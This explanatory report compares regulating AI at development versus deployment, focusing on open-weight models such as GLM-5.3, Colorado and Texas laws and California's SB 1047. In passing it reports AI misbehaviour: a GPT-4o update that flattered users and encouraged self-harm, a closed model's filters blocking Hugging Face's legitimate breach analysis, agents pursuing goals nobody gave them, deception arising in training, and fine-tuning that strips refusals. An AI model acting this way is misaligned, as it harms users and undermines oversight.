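# Regulating AI at Development or Deployment, and the Dispute over Open-Weight Models

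## What can be regulated, and what changes when model weights are public

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by placing duties on the companies that build AI models or on the people and organisations that use them. An AI model is a program that gains its abilities by training on large amounts of data. A general-purpose model can draft letters, screen job applicants and search software for security flaws, so a single model may fall under many laws. After building a model and before others use it, the developer decides how to release it, including who gets access and in what form. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it for anyone to download. Lawmakers disagree about how far, if at all, to restrict these downloadable models, which are called open-weight models.

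Advocates of open release value the lower prices, privacy and research it allows. Safety advocates worry that a developer cannot take back a published model that turns out to help criminals. Much of the argument is about the stage of a model's life at which a proposed rule can address the harm, and whether anyone can apply the rule to a model that is already public.

### Weights, fine-tuning and APIs

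*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides a model's life into training and inference. During training, code running on specialised chips processes data and produces numbers called weights. During inference, the model applies those weights to a user's input to generate an answer. Anyone who has the weights, the code to run them and enough hardware can therefore use the model without involving its developer.

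Hardware limits who can run a large open-weight model. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has 753.3 billion parameters, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. In the 16-bit version that Z.ai published alongside the main one, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, many times the memory of a home computer. Most people who want to use such a model will rent machines or pay somebody else to run it.

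Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, it can also undo the training that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests. An API (application programming interface) gives customers more limited access. Their software sends requests to a model on the provider's servers and receives the answers, but the weights stay on those servers.

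### One model from training to the customer

Z.ai, for example, offered GLM-5.3 first to selected partners, then as a hosted service and finally as a download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence. Z.ai staff helped write the framework, so the account is partly the company's own.

**Training.** Z.ai controlled the data, chips and methods used to train its model. It deliberately improved the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A government that wanted to act this early could require developers to obtain a licence for large training runs, or only to report that one is under way. It could also require them to filter hazardous material out of the training data. Filtering has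 a particular advantage for open-weight models because nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. Tse and colleagues rate it among the most durable defences, but note that a user can still supply the missing information, for example by connecting the model to a collection of documents.

**Internal use.** A developer's staff can use a model long before customers can. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, warns in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that even before release, thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) could pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Tests just before release come too late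 to prevent any of this. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, secure the weights, disclose their safety policies and protect whistleblowers. A legislature could make each of these a legal requirement.

**Release.** The developer still decides alone, but its decision affects everyone else. A regulator could require test results, an outside audit, a waiting period or formal permission. Z.ai voluntarily held back its model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes that restriction as permanent, whereas Z.ai's was temporary.

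**Hosting.** While GLM-5.3 was available only through an API, Z.ai ran the model and could see customers' requests. Once the weights were published, any cloud company with enough chips could offer the same service, and users with enough chips could run the model themselves. A regulator can order hosts to check their customers' identities, keep records, block certain requests and report incidents. It can also order a repository such as Hugging Face, where many developers download models, to take a file down. noze counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, by 2 September 2026. Those figures do not show how many people run the models, since one user may download a file repeatedly and another may pass on a copy.

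**Use.** Finally, a business, which many laws call the deployer, builds the model into a product or relies on it for a decision. Legislators can ban a particular use, require an assessment before a bank scores loan applicants with AI, or require the bank to tell applicants that it uses AI. Courts can award damages after an injury. With a public model, a downstream modifier may have fine-tuned the developer's weights and published the version that the deployer uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts published in February 2026, treats it as unsettled who should be responsible for the harm when a downstream modifier has changed a model for a harmful purpose.

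### Degrees of openness

People often call any model they can download "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must fully describe where the data came from and how it selected and processed them, but it may withhold data it cannot share.

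Most downloadable models fall short of this. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without training code. According to noze, Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word but adds a condition for businesses that sell access to the model. GLM-5.3-Flash uses the MIT licence itself, but it would be open source in the Initiative's sense only if Z.ai also supplied the training code and the information about the data.

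Closed models also differ in how much access outsiders have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts models into seven levels, from fully closed to fully open. Google's Flamingo is at the first level, and outsiders cannot use it at all. Midjourney v7 is available only through its maker's application, Claude 4 through an API, and GPT-5 through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model while OpenAI keeps the weights. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are open-weight. BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, comes with data and code but has restrictions on use. Models at the seventh level have no such restrictions.

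Nobel and colleagues object to any single scale of openness, because a developer can open one component and close another. It can, for example, publish the weights and withhold the data. Even if it publishes both, users still depend on the few companies that sell suitable chips. A law that gives privileges to "open" models therefore has to specify which components a developer must publish to qualify.

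### The controls that end on publication

Every user of a hosted model has to go through the company that hosts it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, and Tse and colleagues largely agree on what this allows the company to do and what a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

| Control | With a hosted model | With copies that others hold |
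|---|---|---|
| Identify users | The provider checks who opens an account | Ends: copies circulate without accounts |
| Log use | The provider records requests and looks for abuse | Ends: the developer sees nothing |
| Block requests and answers | Filters stop harmful material | Ends: users can switch the filters off |
| Enforce a use policy | The provider suspends the customer | Only legal action remains, against users whom the developer can find |
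| Label AI-generated content | The provider adds a watermark or other marker | Unreliable: users can remove the marker |
| Update | The provider corrects the model for everyone at once | Voluntary: each holder decides whether to install the new version |
| Withdraw | The provider shuts the model down or restores an earlier one | Ends: a repository can delist the file, but existing copies still work |

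Casper and colleagues illustrate the last row with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

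Some controls remain after a model's weights are published. Z.ai keeps every control in the table over the version on its own servers, and a cloud company that runs GLM-5.3 for customers can check and log those customers in the same way. Refusals the developer trained into the weights also remain until somebody removes them. But a user who objects to one host's filters can move to another host or run the model on a private machine without filters. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers watch for abuse on comparable hosted services and inspect modified versions that appear in public repositories, but they concede that neither method lets developers see as much as a host can.

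### What users gain

Many users are attracted to open-weight models because no provider controls them. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company. It can also fine-tune the model for a specialised task or for a language that the large providers neglect. Regulators worry that released weights cannot be recalled, but this permanence also protects customers from a supplier changing the model overnight or discontinuing it.

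In *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes treating open models as the problem, cites a study in which closed models cost on average six times as much as open ones. Average prices do not account for differences in quality, and a firm that runs its own model must also pay for machines and staff. Still, the telecommunications company AT&T already relies on open models for about 25 per cent of its AI usage and expects that share to reach 80 per cent. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026, a closed model's safety filters blocked the analysis. The company switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai, which it could run without sending sensitive data outside.

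To weigh such gains against the dangers, many researchers look at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model that only gives criminals what they can already get cheaply adds little risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

### Three kinds of trigger

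A legislature that has chosen a stage must still define who falls under the rule. Use-based rules depend on what someone does with an AI system, just as a speed limit binds the driver of any car, whoever built it. Model-based rules depend on a property of the model, much as aviation authorities certify a type of aircraft before airlines may carry passengers in it. Entity-based rules depend on the company. They are usually compared to banking rules, under which regulators examine how a bank manages its risks as a whole and hold the largest banks to stricter standards.

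The property that model-based rules most often use is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Engineers commonly estimate the total by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data would need

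6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is still below 10²⁶, the threshold that American proposals have typically used. (Many recent models activate only some of their weights for each token, and the estimate then counts only those.) CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the appeal of such a threshold. Compute is fairly easy to measure, it correlates with capability among models of the same type, and a high threshold exempts small developers automatically.

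The correlation between training computation and capability has weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model of 2024 that outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics and almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Models of its kind improve when they spend more computation on each answer, which a count of training operations does not include. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), while progress depended on scale, regulators could follow the chips and electricity to the leading companies and roughly predict what the next model would do. They now stand to lose both abilities. The count itself is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether it should include the computation that generates artificial training data, or a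 failed run that engineers restart halfway.

They would rather regulate any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Such a rule could cover theft of secrets, sabotage by insiders and risky internal use, none of which depends on the size of a particular model. They oppose relying on use-based rules because, they argue, some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, arise in training, and customers can seldom detect or correct them. But a developer that spends less than the threshold would escape the rule however capable its model. Nobel and colleagues note that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories have built models that rival Western ones at much lower cost.

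An entity-based rule can still require a large developer to run tests and secure its weights before publishing them. It will rarely cover those who modify the model afterwards, because few of them spend close to $1 billion, and a foreign developer may be beyond the legislature's reach. A model-based rule can delay a release, but if it also requires the developer to monitor or shut down the model afterwards, the developer can comply only for the copies it runs itself.

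Rules on how AI is used lose the least force when model weights are public. A bank that scores loan applicants with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 is as easy to find as one that uses a closed model, and the law can impose the same requirements on both. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, considers regulation of AI applications broadly feasible and finds the development of frontier models much harder to govern. His distinction holds best for deployers who operate openly. Fraud is already illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses, and a further ban on using AI for it adds little when the police cannot trace the person running a modified copy of a model.

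## Rules on uses: Colorado and Texas

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive U.S. state law on AI. Its duties applied to the use of AI in decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, regardless of the model. Texas considered a similar bill and then passed a much narrower law in 2025. Colorado replaced its 2024 law in 2026, before any company had to comply with it.

### Colorado's 2024 act

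The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one. A decision is consequential if it materially affects whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident obtains education, employment, a financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or a legal service. A system is a substantial factor if its output assists the decision and could change the result. A system that produces a credit score therefore counts if a loan officer reads the score before deciding, even though the officer makes the final decision. The act called these systems "high-risk", a category that Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces to the EU's AI rules.

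The act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, age, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Including "impact" broadens the definition to cover discriminatory effects of a model that nobody intended.

Developers would have had to use reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination, but only in uses they had intended or contracted for. They would also have had to give deployers documents on the training data, the system's known limitations, their tests for discrimination and how a person should monitor the system. A developer that found its system had probably caused discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

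Deployers owed the same reasonable care and had more obligations. Each needed a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Each also had to complete an impact assessment, repeat it at least once a year, and update it within 90 days of a substantial modification to the system. The assessment covered the system's purpose, inputs, outputs, performance measures and monitoring arrangements. In it, the deployer also had to analyse whether the system posed a foreseeable risk of discrimination and state what it had done about that risk. Applicants would have learned beforehand that the deployer used AI. If refused, they could have learned the main reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed.

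Violating the act counted as an unfair trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The act also gave companies a reason to look for problems themselves. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes a defence for companies that followed a recognised framework and found and fixed violations through testing, user feedback or internal review.

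### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 "with reservations". He warned of a complex compliance regime and a patchwork of state laws that could hamper innovation, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Lawmakers tried and failed to amend the act, then delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that a magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April.

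Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May. *Clock is ticking on Colorado's new AI rules* (Luitel, 2026) reports that it had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. The new law still regulates decisions, but it drops the duty of care against discrimination, the risk-management programme, the impact assessment and the 90-day report. It also removes legal services from the list of covered decisions. Where the earlier law covered "AI", the new one covers automated decision-making technology, meaning software that processes personal data and produces scores, rankings, predictions or similar output for decisions about individuals. The duties apply when that output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome.

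Under the new act, a deployer must tell people that it uses such technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data, though not the score itself, and can request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the system, and may not simply defer to its output. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the act, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

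As of December 2026, neither act's duties are in force in Colorado. The 2024 act never took effect, and its successor's duties begin on 1 January 2027. Enforcement will probably start later. According to Luitel, the court's order bars the attorney general from pursuing violations of either act that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's expected request to block the law. xAI can wait until 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules to file that request. The attorney general proposed rules in August, took formal comments until 26 October, and must by statute adopt the final version by 1 January, the day the duties begin.

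### Texas and the test of intent

The first Texas bill, HB 1709 of December 2024, resembled Colorado's 2024 act. AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists duties on developers, distributors and deployers to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with impact assessments for high-risk systems. HB 1709 was replaced in March 2025 by HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June and which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

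Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws* points out that HB 149 has no high-risk category and does not tie duties to lending, hiring or housing. The law also does not require businesses to write risk-management plans or impact assessments. Ackie, Flores and colleagues (2025) argue in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* that most of the compliance burden falls on government bodies. Those bodies may not run social-scoring systems, for example, and must tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system. Everyone else mainly faces a short list of forbidden purposes. Nobody may develop or deploy a system that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or develop or deploy any system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. The law also bans developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing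 child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes.

The intent test narrows Texas's ban on discrimination considerably. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". Suppose a lending model learns from old records that applicants from certain postcodes default more often, and therefore rejects far more Black applicants than white applicants with similar incomes. Colorado's 2024 act would have required the lender to look for that pattern. In Texas, the attorney general would need evidence that someone intended it, such as an instruction to the engineers. A bias that a model picks up from its data leaves no such evidence, and a company does not violate the ban by failing to check for bias.

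The Texas attorney general can demand descriptions of a system's training data, performance and known limitations, but only after a complaint. The company then has 60 days to cure any violation. Each violation it cannot cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

### A bank and its fine-tuned model

Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on its own past loans and uses the resulting score to decide who gets credit.

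Exemptions aside, Colorado's 2024 act would have treated the bank as a deployer and perhaps also as a developer. Its definition of a developer included anyone who deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, and training on past loans could easily create one. The bank's main task would have been to complete an impact assessment, including an overview of the data it used for fine-tuning. The position of the company that published the weights was less clear. The act applied to systems that a developer "gives" away as well as those it sells, so offering the model for free did not exempt the company. But its duty of care covered only intended and contracted uses, and the publisher of a general-purpose model may not have intended it to be used for loans.

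The 2026 act distinguishes developers from deployers more clearly. A firm that builds a system for its own internal use is not a developer, so the bank is only a deployer. It must post the notice, explain refusals and keep records for three years. Federal credit law already requires lenders to send refusal notices, and Colorado accepts the same notice if it also contains what the state requires. The publisher of the weights has no duties if the bank has changed the model's intended use or built the model into a lending system without the publisher's knowledge.

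If a software company fine-tunes the model instead and sells the bank a finished scoring product, that company becomes the developer and owes the bank documentation. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the act voids any contract clause that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. A bank that does the fine-tuning itself has no developer to ask for documentation and must rely on whatever the publisher released with the weights. This can be a problem when an applicant asks for a human review, since the reviewer has to understand the principal factors behind the score. Having the weights lets the bank test the model freely and keep the exact version it used, but a loan officer cannot tell from the weights why the model rejected someone.

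In Texas, HB 1709 would have required the bank to produce a risk-management plan and an impact assessment. HB 149 requires almost nothing from the bank beyond not intending to discriminate, and a federally insured bank counts as compliant if it follows federal and state banking law. The publisher of the weights counts as a developer even if it gives the model away, but it is not liable just because somebody else uses the model in a prohibited way.

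In both states, the bank's duties depend on the loan decision. Public weights mainly affect whether anyone who developed or supplied the model owes the bank information.

### The case for regulating uses

Advocates of use-based rules think this is where the responsibility belongs. A 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, states their position in its title, "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use". Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, makes the case on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups and so has a financial interest in the outcome.

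One argument for rules on uses is that harm depends on context. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* supports the approach of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which pursues fake reviews rather than the makers of the models. A request for help with a glowing review may come from a satisfied customer or a spammer, and a developer would struggle to train a model to tell them apart. A commentary in Fortune (2026) applies the argument to testing before release. Nobody can test how a system will behave with a tool that does not yet exist, so the commentary recommends evaluating systems continuously in real use.

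Perault adds that existing law covers the people who do harm. The law punishes a murderer whatever the weapon, and there is no separate set of rules for how manufacturers make hammers. Laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade practices contain no exception for AI. He accepts that enforcement may need more money and prosecutors may need technical training. But his account of the law is selective. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour rules on large developers, point out that American law regulates medicines product by product.

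Advocates also want to keep research and development unrestricted. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argues that the creator of a general-purpose tool cannot ensure that nobody misuses it. If the law made creators liable anyway, he argues, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to build such tools. This matters especially for open-weight models, whose publishers may earn nothing from a download. Both states give research and development some protection. Colorado's 2026 act excludes systems that their makers use only for research, and the Texas attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

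These advocates do not all want the same law. Howard would regulate AI in high-risk areas such as health care and criminal justice, which is close to what Colorado attempted in 2024. Perault would mostly enforce existing laws and add new ones only where there is evidence of a risk and the laws' benefits exceed their costs. His reasoning fits Texas's HB 149 better than Colorado's 2024 act, and it is almost as strong an argument against that act as against licensing developers.

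### What it costs to cover every deployer

Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute that rules on uses are less burdensome. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. HB 1709, by contrast, would have applied to every company above the small-business threshold that used AI in a covered decision, and legislators proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states. Ball made this argument earlier in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*.

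Ball and Ramakrishnan blame much of HB 1709's burden on its definition of a decision, which included small choices leading to a larger one. For example, an algorithm determines who sees a job advertisement on social media. Read literally, the bill might have required an impact assessment for the posting, and perhaps another if a language model had helped to write the job description. Companies would also have had to answer technical questions that expert researchers find hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that some companies would have avoided AI altogether, while others would have left every decision about it to senior management. They argue that much of the economic benefit of a general-purpose technology comes from decentralised experimentation, which both outcomes would slow.

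HB 1709 never became law, so these costs remain a prediction. Better drafting can also remove the oddest cases. Colorado's 2026 act excludes advertising, search, and tools used only to draft or summarise material for human review. It doesn't require impact assessments, but it also doesn't exempt small businesses, so its lighter duties can apply to very small firms. Technology and banking groups were still objecting to the proposed rules in October 2026, citing conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

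Colorado lowered the cost by giving up much of the prevention. A rejected applicant who receives an explanation learns about only one decision. Discovering that a model disfavours a whole group requires comparing many decisions, and most applicants have no access to the others. The 2024 act required deployers to look for such patterns every year, but neither the 2026 act nor HB 149 requires anyone to do so.

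### Users whom the rules do not reach

Someone who downloads a model to attack computer systems may be impossible to trace, unlike a bank. Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* argues that licence terms have no effect on hostile states, militaries and scammers who already operate outside the law. A notice requirement or a civil fine would have no effect on them either.

The two states' laws were not written with such attackers in mind and generally do not cover them. A break-in at a company is not a consequential decision under either Colorado act. The Texas ban on encouraging crime applies to systems that incite a person to commit one, so it would not normally cover a hacker who uses a model as a tool. Computer-crime law does cover the hacker, as Perault would reply, and the threat of prison deters some people who expect to be caught. HB 149 can also apply to some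 people who modify a model after its release. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight image model solely to make illegal sexual deepfakes and then distributes it violates the act, while the original developer does not. But the attorney general must first identify that person and then prove that the model had no other purpose.

Punishing the offenders who can be found may be acceptable for fraud or fake reviews, because each offence does limited harm and courts can order compensation. It works much less well against an attack that could do enormous damage before anyone identifies the attacker. Howard's list of areas to regulate includes critical infrastructure. A rule on how a power company uses AI might make its grid safer, but it places no obligation on an intruder with a downloaded model.

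## Rules on developers: California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

Rules on uses rarely reach an intruder with a downloaded model, so lawmakers who worry about such attacks have tried to regulate the company that trained it. California's legislature passed SB 1047 for this purpose in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws covering the same small group of companies. SB 1047 and the three later laws all set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, but they place very different duties on a developer that publishes its weights.

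### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model would have been covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year, while the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation.

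The developer's duties concerned "critical harms". One was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without the model, which in effect put a version of marginal risk into the law.

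Most duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, how the tests would cover later modifications, and when the developer would shut the model down. The developer also had to follow the protocol, put senior staff in charge of compliance, and publish a redacted copy.

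The bill imposed further duties before release and before any internal use beyond training and evaluation. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, so a careful developer could have complied even if harm followed. But the bill prohibited use or release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

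Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue over any violation and seek an order to stop it. Developers could be fined only for violations that caused injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, that meant up to about $10 million and then $30 million, in addition to damages.

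The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's machines. The smallest cluster that met the bill's definition could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, so at full capacity it would have needed about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

### Copies and derivatives

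The final text of SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty in a way that let a company that publishes weights comply. It defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of the model and the operation of all copies and derivatives "controlled by" the developer. A publisher had to be able to turn off its own servers but had no duty to shut down copies it did not hold. The bill did not define control, so there could have been a dispute over whether the duty covered a copy that a cloud company ran under contract with the developer.

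The duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm extended further, because it applied to "covered model derivatives" without the limit "controlled by the developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. A developer would not have had to shut down a stranger's copy, but the attorney general could have asked whether the developer had been careless in publishing the weights used to make it.

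A fine-tuning threshold determined when responsibility passed to someone else. A person who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, spending more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on all of a developer's duties. Suppose a company publishes a model that cost $150 million to train. A rival that spends $40 million and uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune it becomes a developer, but a hospital that spends $50,000 adapting it to medical records does not, nor does a criminal who spends $500 training it to stop refusing harmful requests.

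The criminal's copy reveals a drafting problem. The definition of a derivative included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, the definition leaves out every copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less, including the kind most likely to have its safeguards removed. The legislature probably did not intend that result, since it required developers to test for the effects of later modifications, expressly including the removal of safeguards. The attorney general could also have argued that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm. But a publisher could not have known in advance how a court would read the definition.

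Developers also could not have used a licence to shift liability to users, because the bill would have voided any contract term that did so in exchange for access to the model.

### The amendments

Legislators added some of these limits in response to criticism of earlier drafts. Critics pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone would eventually cover ordinary companies. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, legislators added the $100 million condition to address this. The fine-tuning threshold partly addressed the objection about derivatives, because a publisher would no longer be responsible as the developer of a model that another company had rebuilt at great expense.

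Other changes made the bill stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing an exemption from some of the bill's duties and requiring outside audits from 2028. The final bill moved the audit requirement up to 2026. The committee also wanted a Board of Frontier Models to oversee a new Frontier Model Division. The final bill dropped the division but kept the board, with one of its nine seats reserved for a member of the open-source community.

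### Supporters, opponents and the veto

ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, called it a "commonsense measure" that would turn promises the large AI companies had already made into law. A company can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor breaks its own, but a legal duty binds them both. Supporters could also point out that the bill applied only to companies able to spend $100 million training a single model, and that such companies could afford to test it.

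The case for acting before release is strongest for open-weight models, since the developer has to take any precautions before it publishes the weights. On this view, SB 1047 applied the same standard to open and closed models and so did not discriminate against open release. An open release needs more testing to meet that standard because nobody can undo it.

Opponents argued that the same standard penalised openness. A court could judge whether a developer had been careful by comparing its safeguards with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A developer that publishes its weights has no account checks, filters or usage logs for copies that others hold, so it might look careless by comparison even if it had tested thoroughly. Its lawyers might well advise it to keep the weights private. Much of the harm would then fall on the start-ups, universities and hospitals that build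 on free models, although the bill gave them no duties. This argument is better than Jeremy Howard's warning that liability would favour big businesses, since only big businesses were training models this expensive.

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody knows how many companies would have stopped publishing their weights. Much would have depended on how courts read "unreasonable risk". If they had treated the removal of safeguards as a foreseeable result of publication, publishing a model with dangerous underlying abilities would have been very hard to defend. If they had looked mainly at how much risk the release added beyond existing tools, most open models of 2024 would probably have met the standard.

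Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, his main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. It would have exempted a small model in a high-risk setting but imposed heavy duties on a large model doing harmless work. A law such as Colorado's can cover a small model used by a lender, so the two kinds of rule can work together. His objection is stronger where small models are themselves dangerous, a possibility that became more plausible in the month of the veto.

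### Why training compute became a poorer proxy

Ball and Ramakrishnan make this point in detail, with SB 1047 as their main example. They object that training compute is a good proxy only while it largely determines what a model can do. They don't mind the use of a proxy in itself, since laws rely on proxies all the time. Nothing in the research literature showed that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations, but most supporters had only wanted a rough line around the generation after GPT-4 and Claude 3.

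In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and receives a reward for good ones. Through this training o1 learned to reason at length before answering, so its performance no longer depended on training compute alone. A few months later the smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding.

The training process changed too. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, around 99 per cent of a model's training compute went into the initial stage, in which it learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20 per cent. Developers had found a way to add a great deal of capability with comparatively little compute, so a model could improve substantially while barely moving closer to a threshold based on total compute. Developers can also run dozens of small models together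 on one task, and each model may be below the threshold even if the combined system is as capable as a large one.

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. As AI advances, models well behind the leading ones will pass 10²⁶ operations, and regulators will use scarce expertise on systems that no longer warrant it. An agency could keep raising the threshold, as SB 1047 provided, but it would still have to decide what counts as training. States might decide this differently, so that the same model was covered in one and exempt in another. Companies would also have a reason to design models that stay just below the threshold.

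A legislature could instead regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be worse for now. Such abilities are hardest to measure during training, when some of them first appear. Developers would also have a good reason not to test for them, since finding one would bring the model under regulation.

### The company as a steadier target

Their alternative is to regulate companies that spend heavily on advanced AI. The list of leading developers changes much more slowly than the list of leading models, and a legislator without technical training can follow a company's spending.

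This also removes the need to decide when a model is new. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to tools, and a law that requires a report for each new model has to specify which of these changes count. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in any model it is training, storing or running. It would also report any decision it made in between that was likely to increase capability or risk substantially.

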